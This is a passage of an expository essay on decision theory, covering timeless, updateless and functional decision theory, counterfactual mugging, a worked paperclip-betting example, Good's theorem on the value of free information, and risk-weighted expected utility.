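Yudkowsky started from the diagrams that many causal theorists use, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. A causal theorist works out what would happen if she acted differently by changing the act in her diagram, cutting the arrows that lead into it, and following the arrows that lead out. In Newcomb's problem no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so changing the act leaves the prediction the same, and she takes both boxes.

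A timeless agent's diagram also includes the abstract computation that produces its decision. "Abstract" means that the computation is not tied to a particular brain or machine. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if a predictor works out what your decision process will conclude, the prediction and your act both depend on the output of the same computation.

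A timeless agent imagines a different choice by changing the output of the computation and following the arrows from there. In Newcomb's problem, this changes both the act and the prediction, so the agent gets the same expected values as the evidential theorist and takes one box. Unlike the evidential theorist, it changes the prediction because the prediction depends on the computation, and it would not change something that merely tends to accompany the act.

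Yudkowsky invented Newcomb's Soda to show this difference. In a study, you drink one of two sodas without knowing which. Half of the participants get Chocolate Soda, which gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns them $1,000,000 at the end. The other half get Vanilla Soda, which gives them an unconscious desire for vanilla ice cream and earns them nothing. You then choose an ice cream, and you get $1,000 if you eat vanilla. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda.

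An evidential theorist calculates that chocolate is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so she eats chocolate. A timeless agent eats vanilla, because nobody chose its soda by predicting what it would eat. If it imagines its decision process reaching a different conclusion, the soda it drank stays the same, and vanilla gets it $1,000 more. The same agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

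Yudkowsky supports this combination by arguing that evidential and causal theorists would each prefer to commit in advance to the choice a timeless agent makes without a prior commitment. Before she drinks the soda, an evidential theorist would rather commit to vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her, a causal theorist would rather commit to taking one box.

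The theory also applies to choices involving other people who reason exactly as you do. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma in Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, two identical agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A causal theorist assigns some fixed probability p to the other agent cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2p to her and defecting 2p + 1, so she defects whatever p is. A timeless agent sees that the same computation produces both agents' choices, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each, and it cooperates.

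### Why the original timeless theory refuses to pay

Yudkowsky's original timeless decision theory changes what an agent holds fixed when it imagines another choice, but the agent still updates on what it has observed. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* contrasts updateless theories with timeless theories of this kind. An updating timeless agent does well when its payoff depends only on how it responds to the observations it actually makes. An updateless agent also does well when its payoff depends on how it would have responded to other observations.

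In counterfactual mugging, the payoff after heads depends on how you would respond to tails. An updating timeless agent that has seen tails can recognize that its computation also determined Omega's prediction. But the prediction affects its wealth only if the coin landed heads, and the agent now gives heads a probability of 0. It therefore compares −$100 with $0 and refuses to pay.

Choosing a policy is not enough by itself either. In Newcomb's problem, you observe nothing before you choose, so each policy is just one of the two acts. A causal theorist who compares policies after the predictor has left still holds the prediction fixed and takes both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein therefore separate two ideas in updateless decision theory. The first is to choose policies before updating. The second is to imagine the decision algorithm giving a different output, including all the consequences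 wherever the algorithm runs or someone predicts it. They credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with discovering the second idea independently.

### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) combined Yudkowsky's diagrams with an agent that doesn't update in the usual way. They call the agent's decision process a decision function because it takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. A functional decision theorist asks which output of this function would have the best results.

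Their formulas show how this differs from the two older theories. Let V be the utility the agent ends up with, x its observations and a possible act a. The expression do(…) means that the agent sets something in its diagram by hand and changes only what depends on it. Each agent chooses the act with the highest expected value of V:

- Evidential: E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)
- Causal: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
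- Functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for its diagram. The evidential and causal formulas both contain "Obs = x", so the agent updates on what it has observed. In the functional formula, x appears only inside the decision function, so a new observation changes which output the agent is choosing but not its probabilities, as in Dai's procedure.

The effect is easiest to see in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Box A contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicts that you will take only B when you see that it is full. Suppose you see that B is full. Taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking only B gets you $1,000,000, so causal and evidential theorists take both. The predictor expects this, so she usually leaves B empty for them.

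A functional decision theorist takes only B, even though she can see the money. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that she would take both boxes if B were empty. If her function returns "take only B" on seeing a full box, she can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

If it returns "take both", she can expect

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

When a functional decision theorist imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that B would probably have been empty, even though she can see that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this case has the same structure as another, in which you are dying in the desert and a driver finds you. She rescues you only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 in the city. You gain nothing by paying once you are safe, but a functional decision theorist pays.

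She also pays in counterfactual mugging, because she compares the outputs of her function without first giving heads a probability of 0.

Whether a functional decision theorist follows through on a threat or promise still depends on the numbers. In another of their cases, a blackmailer can threaten to publish something that would cost you $1,000,000 unless you pay $1,000, but makes the threat only after predicting that you will pay. If you would refuse, the blackmailer threatens you only by mistake. With a 0.09% chance of a mistake, refusing costs you $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 you would lose by paying, so a functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the blackmailer's letter. If the chance were above 0.1%, she would pay.

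The published formula chooses an act, not a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies, but that the difference doesn't matter for the problems in their paper. It would matter for Dai's two copies, because the function's outputs on inputs 1 and 2 are separate items in the diagram. Changing one doesn't determine what the other should be, so the agent has to make the same guess as in UDT 1.0.

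Dai has not adopted their diagrams. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, Soares reports that Dai hopes for a method closer to evidential decision theory, in which the agent conditions on its own output as it would on any other uncertain fact of logic or mathematics. Both approaches require the agent to know what would follow if its algorithm returned a different output, and neither yet has a complete account of how to work this out.

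The main theories can be compared by what the agent chooses and what it holds fixed:

| Theory | Does the agent choose actions or policies? | What does it hold fixed when imagining another choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Actions, after updating | Its observations and everything its act doesn't cause, including past predictions |
| Evidential decision theory | Actions, after updating | Only its observations; anything correlated with the act can change |
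| Timeless decision theory (2010) | Actions, after updating | Its observations and everything that doesn't depend on the output of its computation |
| UDT 1.0 (2009) | Actions, by the prior | Everything that doesn't depend on its output for the present input |
| UDT 1.1 (2010) | Policies, by the prior | Everything that doesn't depend on its policy |
| Functional decision theory (2017) | Actions in the published formula and policies in the version its inventors prefer, in both cases without updating | Everything that doesn't depend on the output of its decision function |

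## What choosing a policy recovers in the double bet

Updateless agents did better in counterfactual mugging because someone predicted how they would act, but nobody predicts how Clippy will act in kilobug's double bet. To see whether choosing a policy still helps him, we can compare his best policy with the alternatives. The values in his original bets are too close together to show this well, so the example below uses invented bets with larger differences.

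### A new pair of bets

Clippy has 16 paperclips, and his utility is still the square root of the number he owns, so it starts at 4. A bookmaker offers him two bets, each on its own fair coin. In B1, he wins 33 paperclips or loses 12. In B2, he wins 84 or loses 16. He must accept or decline B2 before the bookmaker tosses the coin for B1, and she lets him take B2 only if he is certain to have the 16 paperclips he might lose.

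If Clippy chooses myopically, he judges B1 by itself. It will leave him with either 49 paperclips or 4, so its expected utility is (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. That is more than the utility of 4 he gets by declining, so he accepts. When the bookmaker then offers him B2, he can't enter, because he may have only 4 paperclips.

If he considers both offers from the start, he finds that B2 is better. It leaves him with 100 paperclips or none, for an expected utility of (10 + 0)/2 = 5. He can't take both bets, so his best policy is to refuse B1 and accept B2.

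Now suppose the bookmaker settles B1 before Clippy has to answer B2. If Clippy loses B1, he has 4 paperclips and a utility of 2, and he can't enter B2. If he wins, he has 49 paperclips, and B2 would leave him with 133 or 33. Accepting B2 then gives him an expected utility of (11.53 + 5.74)/2 = 8.64, against 7 if he declines. So he does best by accepting B1, and then accepting B2 if he wins, for an overall expected utility of (2 + 8.64)/2 = 5.32.

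| What Clippy does | Expected utility | Equivalent in guaranteed paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses both bets | 4.00 | 16.0 |
| Accepts B1 without considering B2 | 4.50 | 20.3 |
| Refuses B1 and accepts B2 | 5.00 | 25.0 |
| Accepts B1, sees the result, and accepts B2 if he has won | 5.32 | 28.3 |

A myopic Clippy has an information loss of 5.32 − 4.50 = 0.82. Choosing the best policy in advance recovers 0.50 of this. The other 0.32 is the value of information, meaning how much better he can expect to do if he observes the result before choosing. He would give up about 1.8 paperclips beforehand to have B1 settled first. (The table might suggest 3.3, but he would also have to pay when he loses B1 and has hardly any paperclips left.)

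The figures don't depend on the bookmaker's rule about B2, which keeps the example simple. Without the rule, Clippy could accept both bets, lose both, and owe 12 paperclips. If that debt has a utility of −9, accepting both bets before either result is known is worth (11.53 + 5.74 + 9.38 − 9)/4 = 4.41. So after accepting B1, he would decline B2 anyway, and the table would stay the same.

### Why no policy recovers the rest

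If Clippy sees the same thing whether he has won or lost B1, then under any policy he must respond to B2 the same way in both cases. He would like to accept B2 only after winning B1, so he can't adopt the policy he would prefer.

If he can see the result, he can still follow any of the policies he had before, by ignoring what he sees. The policies that cannot depend on an observation are therefore a subset of those that can. If X is the smaller set of policies, Y the larger one, and V(π) the value of a policy π, then

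max V(π) over X ≤ max V(π) over Y.

The best policy in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the larger set's best policy is at least as good, and for Clippy it is better.

Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, use this reasoning to argue that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. In their example, you can bet on heads or on tails. If you can also make your bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow, you have four options: heads in either case, tails in either case, heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or the reverse. The first two are the bets you could have made anyway, so having the longer list can't be worse for you.

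Ahmed and Salow point out that the argument only requires the agent to rank its options consistently enough for numbers to represent the ranking. V doesn't have to be expected utility, so the advice also applies to people who are averse to risk in utility itself and violate the independence axiom.

### Good's theorem on free information

People usually make their acts depend on the world by finding something out and then doing what seems best. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by doing this, provided the information is free. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should make new observations when a probability based on little evidence can be as correct, relative to that evidence, as one based on a lot. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes several forerunners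 of the proof, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The agent maximizes expected utility, and is certain that after the observation she will update by conditional probability and maximize expected utility again.
- The observation tells her exactly which one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true, and these cover every case.
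- The observation is free. It costs nothing, and it changes neither the available acts nor how good their outcomes are.
- The state of the world doesn't depend on her act or on whether she makes the observation.

Call the possible observations E₁ to Eₙ, and write EU(A | Eₖ) for the expected utility of act A by the probabilities conditional on Eₖ. If the agent chooses now, she must pick one act for all cases, so the most she can expect is

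max over A of Σ P(Eₖ) × EU(A | Eₖ).

If she observes first, she can pick the best act for each case, and expects

Σ P(Eₖ) × [max over A of EU(A | Eₖ)].

Good's theorem states that the second quantity is at least as large as the first. To prove it, let A* be the act she would choose now. A* is still available whatever she observes, so the act she then chooses has at least as high an expected utility as A* given that observation. This is true for every Eₖ, so it is also true of the average over them. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sums up the proof by saying that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

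The two quantities are equal only if one act would be best whatever the agent observed. *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth 2023) gives an example in which horses A and B are equally likely to win a race. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so without more information it is better not to bet. But A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, and B has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. If you hear an accurate weather forecast first, you can bet on the likelier winner and expect 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25. A forecast that left both horses' chances unchanged would be worth nothing.

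*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to uncertain evidence, which changes the agent's probabilities without making her certain of anything new.

### When the theorem's assumptions fail

The assumptions rule out some ordinary cases. In one that Schwarz adapts from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, you would rather read a crime novel than a biography, and you can look up who the villain is before you choose. The information is free, but you shouldn't look, because knowing the villain would make one of the outcomes, reading the novel, less enjoyable.

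Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which a clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 unmarked directions. A glance tells you where the hand is to within one position. For 60 cents each, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the hand is at an odd position, or one that pays $1 if it is at an even position. Suppose it is at 53. A glance tells you only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you give "even" a probability of 2/3 and buy the losing bet. The same thing happens wherever the hand is. You know this in advance, so you should not look, even though looking is free.

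The possible observations in this example overlap, since 53 is consistent with what you would see at 52 and at 54. The example also requires that you can't tell exactly what your evidence is. If you could, you would know the hand was at 53, because only a hand there leaves 52, 53 and 54 as the possible positions. Ahmed and Salow accept that this account of perception is controversial, and argue only that Good's theorem depends on its being false.

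Neth questions the assumption that the agent is certain she will update correctly. Someone might always update by conditional probability and still have good reason to doubt that she will do so next time. For example, Neth prefers not to know whose paper he is grading, because he might give too much weight to the student's earlier marks.

None of this applies to Clippy. He can read the result of a coin toss exactly, he has no doubts about his own calculations, and knowing the result doesn't make his paperclips less valuable to him. He should therefore want to see the result of B1 before he answers B2. Agents who violate the independence axiom may refuse free information even when the other assumptions hold.

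### Conditional orders

Clippy can get the full 5.32 without learning the result of B1 if the bookmaker accepts a conditional order. Clippy accepts B1 and tells her, "Enter me for B2 only if I win B1." If he loses B1, he keeps 4 paperclips and has a utility of 2. If he wins, the order takes effect and is worth 8.64. The average is 5.32, the same as when he could see the result. The order also satisfies the bookmaker's rule, since it enters him for B2 only when he has 49 paperclips.

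This shows that Clippy doesn't need to see the result of B1, as long as his answer to B2 depends on it. In a similar example from Ahmed and Salow, you place a bet through a computer that can detect what the coin is made of, and you program it to choose according to the material. You may never find out what the material was.

Choosing a policy cannot create the option of placing a conditional order. A policy connects the agent's own observations to its actions, while a conditional order lets someone or something else respond to a fact the agent has not observed. Clippy can therefore place one only if the bookmaker is willing to wait. In kilobug's story, Daneel is a hunter-gatherer who has eaten an unknown fruit, and he can't arrange to fight his rival only if the fruit turns out to be harmless.

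### Planning ahead while updating

Clippy recovers 0.50 by choosing the best policy, but an ordinary agent that updates can recover the same amount if it thinks about its later choices before making the first one. Such a Clippy reasons backwards. If he accepts B1, he will be unable to enter B2 and can expect 4.5. If he refuses B1, he will accept B2 when it comes, because 5 is more than 4. So he refuses B1. Planning around one's own predicted choices in this way is called sophisticated choice.

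When the bookmaker offers Clippy B2, he updates on the offer but learns nothing about either coin from it. Accepting is still worth 5, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. An updateless Clippy compares the same options using the same probabilities, and also gets 5.

Soares and Fallenstein think choosing a policy does better than updating wherever the two lead to different acts, because an agent that chooses policies can always pick the one that matches what an updating agent would do. This is another subset argument. It shows that the best policy is at least as good as updating by the agent's prior, but not that it is better in any particular case, and in the double bet it is no better.

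### When the second offer may not come

So far Clippy has known that the bookmaker would offer him both bets. Suppose instead that she offers B2 only with probability q. If he refuses B1, he will have an expected utility of 5 if B2 comes and 4 if it doesn't, which gives

5q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + q.

If he accepts B1, he can expect 4.5 whether or not the bookmaker offers B2, since he couldn't enter it anyway. He should refuse B1 if q is greater than one half and accept it if q is less. For example, refusing is worth 4.8 at q = 0.8 but only 4.2 at q = 0.2. If he accepts B1 at q = 0.2 and she then offers him B2, he has been unlucky but has not made a mistake.

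In a comment on kilobug's post, mfb suggested that Clippy should try to predict future bets in this way. mfb also guessed, purely by intuition, that a little extra caution about the first bet would work well for a wide range of later offers. In this example, caution helps only if the later offer is likely enough. Clippy loses 0.5 by refusing B1, and he gains 1 if B2 comes. If he always distrusted unsettled bets, he would refuse B1 in some cases where he should accept it.

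A Clippy who plans ahead loses the most from the delay in settling B1 when q = 1/2. If the bookmaker settled B1 at once, Clippy would always accept it and could expect 4.5(1 − q) + 5.32q = 4.5 + 0.82q. At q = 1/2 this is 4.91, but with the delay he can expect only 4.5, a loss of 0.41. When B2 is certain to come, the loss is 0.32.

He could also benefit from learning in advance whether the bookmaker will offer B2. He would then refuse B1 if she was going to offer B2 and accept it if she wasn't, for an expected utility of 5q + 4.5(1 − q). At q = 1/2 that is 4.75, which is 0.25 more than he can expect without knowing. By Good's theorem, this information can't lower his expected utility, and it leaves it unchanged if q is 0 or 1.

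An updating agent can do all these calculations. Its prior includes the chance that B2 will come, and nothing it could do if B2 comes changes what it gets if B2 doesn't.

### Adding a predictor to B1

To make the theories disagree, we can leave out B2 and add a predictor to B1. If Clippy loses B1, she asks him for 1 paperclip. If he wins, she gives him 15 extra paperclips, but only if she has predicted that he would have given her the paperclip after losing. Suppose for now that she is always right, and that Clippy knows all this beforehand.

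| Policy after a loss | Utility if he wins B1 | Utility if he loses B1 | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 paperclip | √64 = 8 | √3 = 1.73 | 4.87 |
| Refuse to pay | √49 = 7 | √4 = 2 | 4.50 |

An updateless Clippy adopts the policy of handing over a paperclip if he loses, although this lowers his utility from 2 to 1.73. An updating Clippy who has lost considers only the lower utility and refuses. The predictor knows that he would refuse, so he doesn't get the 15 paperclips if he wins. His expected utility before the toss is therefore only 4.5.

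Planning ahead doesn't help the updating Clippy this time. He can foresee that he would refuse to pay after a loss, but he can't prevent it unless he can bind himself beforehand.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If she is right with probability r, whichever policy Clippy has, then a policy of paying raises his expected utility after a win by 2r − 1 and lowers his utility after a loss by 0.27. Paying is better, as judged by the prior, if r exceeds about 0.63. This threshold is higher than in Nesov's counterfactual mugging because the reward is smaller relative to the payment.

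An updating Clippy would be better off here if he had to answer without knowing the result. Suppose there is no predictor, and the bookmaker asks him before the toss whether he will give up 1 paperclip after a loss in return for 15 more after a win. He agrees, because this is worth 4.87 to him. With the predictor, he sees that he has lost and then refuses, so he can expect 4.5. Seeing the result before he answers leaves him 0.37 worse off, even though the information is free.

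This doesn't contradict Good's theorem. The proof works by choosing the best act for each observation separately, which assumes that the act chosen after one observation doesn't affect the payoff after another. That assumption is false here. Schwarz describes another case in which a prediction makes free information harmful. A psychologist puts $1 into one of two boxes, choosing the one she thinks you would take if you had no evidence about where the money was. Someone then offers you a note naming the box with the money, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. According to causal decision theory, you should leave it unread. If you choose without reading it, you can expect the full $1. If you read it, you will take the box it names and can expect only $0.90.

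The updateless Clippy's extra 0.37 comes from the predictor's reward, and he knows no more about the coin than before. If the bookmaker also offered him B2 on the original terms, he should still refuse B1, because B2 is worth 5 to him and B1 with the predictor is worth only 4.87.

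## Risk attitudes that make free information unwelcome

Clippy's caution came entirely from his concave utility function. He maximized expected utility, so free information could harm him only when a predictor responded to his policy. An agent that is averse to risk in utility itself can end up worse off by seeing the result of an ordinary coin toss, even if nobody predicts anything.

### The Allais paradox with its usual figures

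The urn of red, green and blue balls was a compact version of Allais's own case, which usually has prizes in the millions. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, set it out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. With the usual prizes, the four lotteries are:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
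| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 makes them rich for certain. They also prefer L4 to L3, because both will probably pay nothing and L4 has the bigger prize. As with the urn, these preferences violate the independence axiom, because the two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and both lotteries in a pair pay the same on those tickets.

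Now suppose someone offers to tell you, before you choose, whether your ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, your choice makes no difference. If it is, you face the same choice in both pairs, between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If you would then gamble, accepting the offer in the first pair amounts to taking L2, which you like less than L1. If you would then take the sure million, accepting the offer in the second pair amounts to taking L3, which you like less than L4. So you should refuse the free information in one of the two pairs.

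### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that permits these preferences, most fully in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. To apply it, list the utilities of a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility of the gamble is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

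The calculation starts with the worst outcome, since the agent is certain to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p², so an improvement with a probability of 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4.

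This explains the second coffee drinker's preference. One cup for certain is worth 1 to her, while a coin flip between no cups and two is worth 0 + r(0.5) × 2 = 0.5.

It also accounts for the Allais preferences. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. With r(p) = p², L1 is worth 1 and L2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.990, so the agent prefers L1. L3 is worth 0.11² = 0.012 and L4 is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.020, so she prefers L4.

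Doody (2023) explains in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking* that Buchak thinks such preferences are rational because people may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst outcome or how widely its outcomes vary. In expected utility theory, each outcome adds its utility times its probability to a gamble's value, whatever the other outcomes are. Buchak thinks that an agent must also decide how much a good chance of doing well makes up for a small chance of doing badly, and that her beliefs and desires don't settle this. Her utilities describe her goals, and the function r describes how she pursues them.

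Doody doubts that the formula measures aversion to risk correctly. In his example, a horse has a 1/4 chance of winning a race. A bet on the horse is worth 4 units of utility if the horse wins and 2 if it loses, and a bet against the horse is worth 1 if it wins and 3 if it loses. With r(p) = p², both bets are worth 2.125. But letting a fair coin decide between them is worth only 2.031, although this has the same average payoff and variance as either bet. Doody concludes that the theory sometimes gives a gamble a lower value even though it is no riskier. He points out that the coin flip's wider range of outcomes does not by itself make it riskier than either bet.

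### A coin that is better left unseen

An invented example shows how such preferences affect later choices. Someone tosses a fair coin. On tails, the agent gets 10 units of utility and has nothing to decide. On heads, she chooses between 3 for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of 4.2 and a 20% chance of nothing. Her risk function is r(p) = p².

Before the toss, a plan to gamble on heads gives her a 10% chance of 0, a 40% chance of 4.2 and a 50% chance of 10. It is worth

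0.9² × 4.2 + 0.5² × (10 − 4.2) = 3.402 + 1.45 = 4.852.

A plan to take the 3 is worth 3 + 0.5² × 7 = 4.75, so she would rather plan to gamble. But once she has seen heads, the gamble is worth only 0.8² × 4.2 = 2.688, so she prefers the 3.

Her preference reverses because the chance of ending up with nothing doubles from 10% to 20% when she learns that the coin landed heads. Before the toss, gambling lowers the weight on the first 3 units from 1 to 0.81, a loss of 0.57, and raises the weight on the next 1.2 units from 0.25 to 0.81, a gain of 0.672. After heads, the loss is 1.08 and the gain is 0.768.

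Her preference about what to do on heads also depends on the 10 she would get on tails, which violates the independence axiom. If tails paid nothing, the safe plan would be worth 0.75 beforehand and the plan to gamble 0.672, so she would choose the safe plan and keep to it.

Suppose she is a sophisticated chooser. If she is going to see the coin, she expects to take the 3 on heads, so the arrangement is worth 4.75 to her. If she can instead leave instructions and never see the coin, she will tell someone to gamble for her if it lands heads, and the arrangement is worth 4.852. She therefore prefers not to look, and would give up as much as 0.102 from every outcome to avoid seeing the coin.

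A resolute chooser adopts the plan to gamble and carries it out after seeing heads, so the arrangement is worth 4.852 to her whether she looks or not. An updateless agent does the same, provided that it ranks policies by risk-weighted expected utility. (The UDT 1.1 formula ranks them by ordinary expected utility, so one has to replace that part.)

### Why policy choice removes this penalty

In the double bet, no policy could recover Clippy's last 0.32, because he couldn't respond to a result he had not seen. In the coin example, the agent has the same two plans whether or not she sees the coin, because she has a decision to make only if the coin lands heads. Seeing it harms her only because she then abandons the plan she prefers, so she loses nothing if she keeps to that plan.

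This holds for any agent who can carry out whatever policy she adopts and who values a policy by the chances it gives her of each outcome, because adding policies to her options cannot make the best one worse. Campbell-Moore and Salow remark that resolute choice preserves the rule "always gather free evidence" only "somewhat trivially". A resolute agent can always look at the evidence and then act as if she had not.

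Doody describes another penalty of this kind. An agent with r(p) = p² can open one of two doors. Behind the first, she can choose either of the two horse bets, each worth 2.125 to her, or a sure 2.125. Behind the second is a sure 2.0625. She has no reason to favour any of the three prizes behind the first door, so she thinks she is equally likely to pick each. That makes the first door worth only 2 to her, so she opens the second, although she prefers every prize behind the first. If she settles on one prize in advance and sticks to it, the first door is worth 2.125. Doody accepts Johanna Thoma's argument that, with resolute choice, Buchak's theory gives nearly the same advice as expected utility theory, and so considers this solution a Pyrrhic victory for Buchak's theory.

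Policy choice does not help if the agent dislikes the way a risk unfolds. In *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, Dillenberger (2010) reports that experiments suggest people are more averse to a risk when they see it resolve gradually. He models people who evaluate a gamble in stages, working backwards from the last. If our agent applied Buchak's formula in this way, she would replace the gamble on heads by its later value, 2.688, and the plan to gamble would be worth 2.688 + 0.25 × 7.312 = 4.516. She would then prefer the safe plan both before and after the toss. Her plans would agree with her later choices, but she would still give up 0.102 to have the coin and the gamble settled together, and no policy could spare her that loss.

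### Wakker's argument for independence

In *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988), the economist Peter Wakker argues that aversion to information counts against every theory that drops the independence axiom. He starts from an agent who prefers one lottery to another but reverses her preference when each is mixed with the same third lottery. In the coin example, she prefers 3 for certain to the gamble, but prefers the gamble when both options have an even chance of being replaced by 10.

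Now she is offered free information about which part of the mixture she will get. If she accepts, she will take the 3 on heads, which amounts to choosing the mixture she likes less. She can choose the mixture she likes more if she declines, so she strictly prefers to decline. Any violation of independence produces a case like this, so an agent who never declines free information must satisfy the axiom. Wakker thought it desirable that agents who follow a theory of rational choice always welcome free information, so he counted the result in favour of independence.

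The first of three objections Wakker answers is that information may change the situation in other ways, for example by frightening the agent. Wakker excludes such cases by assumption and says that anyone who cares about these effects should include them in the description of the problem. The same applies to the paperwork for kilobug's trip. Another objection is that people may want information because it leaves them fewer cases to think about, and Wakker excludes this motive too.

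The remaining objection is that the argument might be circular by presupposing dynamic consistency, which is more or less equivalent to independence. Wakker replies that the agent only has to foresee her later choice, whether or not she approves of it, and have no means of fixing it in advance.

A resolute or updateless agent can follow through on a plan she chose in advance, so Wakker's argument doesn't apply to her. She can violate independence and still accept all free information. Wakker's result therefore shows that a sophisticated chooser cannot do both, but it leaves open whether a rational agent should be a sophisticated chooser.

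### The 1989 commentaries

Sobel (1989), one of three commentators who replied the following year, pointed out in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"* that Wakker lets a single chance event settle both mixtures. Suppose instead that separate coins settle the mixture with the gamble and the mixture with the 3. If our agent can see both coins before choosing, she can get the 10 by picking a mixture whose coin landed tails, unless both landed heads. This is worth 3 + 0.75² × 7 = 6.94 to her, which is more than 4.852, so she welcomes the information. Wakker agreed that his argument shows only that anyone who violates independence will be averse to information in some cases.

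Irving LaValle took Wakker's argument to support evaluating complete plans in advance when independence fails, instead of working backwards through the decision tree. But he warned that this makes planning much harder. An agent who satisfies independence can replace a distant part of the tree with a single number. If she violates it, the details of that part may affect her first choice, so she would have to describe everything in her future that matters to her. kilobug had a similar worry about foreseeing all later bets, and here it applies even to branches the agent already knows she will not reach.

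David Kelsey asked whether it is always rational to accept information. In his example, a woman may carry a gene that would kill her at around 40. She could decline a test even if the result would not change her options, because she doesn't want to live knowing she will die young. Wakker replied that the test would then change her utilities, so the case falls outside the argument.

Kelsey also noted that free information has no value in Wakker's example to an expected utility maximizer, who has only one choice to make and makes it the same way with or without the information. Kelsey thought this might hold for every decision rule, but it is not true in general, since Clippy would pay to see the result of B1 before answering B2.

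### Misleading evidence and accurate beliefs

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that a cautious person might avoid evidence she knows to be true because it can still mislead her, and the chance of better evidence may not make up for this risk.

Pettigrew (2024) gives an example of misleading evidence in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. You think sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. If you learn that it isn't raining, going out has the higher expected utility, but if it is windy, you would have done better at home.

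If going out in the sun is instead worth 15, an agent with r(p) = p² goes out when she hears that it isn't raining, because going out is then worth 6 + 0.25 × 9 = 8.25 and staying in is worth a certain 8. But before she hears, she values finding out whether it is raining and acting on the answer at only 7.67, so she prefers to stay in without asking. Once again, she could listen and keep to a plan of staying in.

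Evidence also matters to people who want to know the truth but have nothing to decide. Buchak suggested that avoiding evidence might be acceptable for practical purposes but a mistake for someone who wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue against this suggestion. They suppose that the agent values only the accuracy of her credence, or degree of belief, in one proposition X, and that she uses her own risk function to weigh possible gains in accuracy.

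An accuracy measure assigns a score to a credence x, depending on whether X is true (v = 1) or false (v = 0). Campbell-Moore and Salow require that an agent with a given credence should not expect any other fixed credence to score better, since she would otherwise have a reason to change her mind without new evidence. The usual measure, −(v − x)², fails this requirement for r(p) = p². They use

A(x, v) = −(v − x)² / max(x, 1 − x),

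which satisfies it. A score of 0 is perfect, and lower scores are worse.

In their main example, the agent's credence in X is 0.65, and a piece of evidence would either raise it to 0.7 or lower it to 0.6, with equal probability. If she avoids the evidence, her risk-weighted expected score is −0.65 + 0.65² × 0.462 = −0.455. If she gathers it, the four possible results are:

| What happens | Probability | Accuracy |
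|---|---|---|
| Credence rises to 0.7, X is false | 0.15 | −0.700 |
| Credence falls to 0.6, X is false | 0.20 | −0.600 |
| Credence falls to 0.6, X is true | 0.30 | −0.267 |
| Credence rises to 0.7, X is true | 0.35 | −0.129 |

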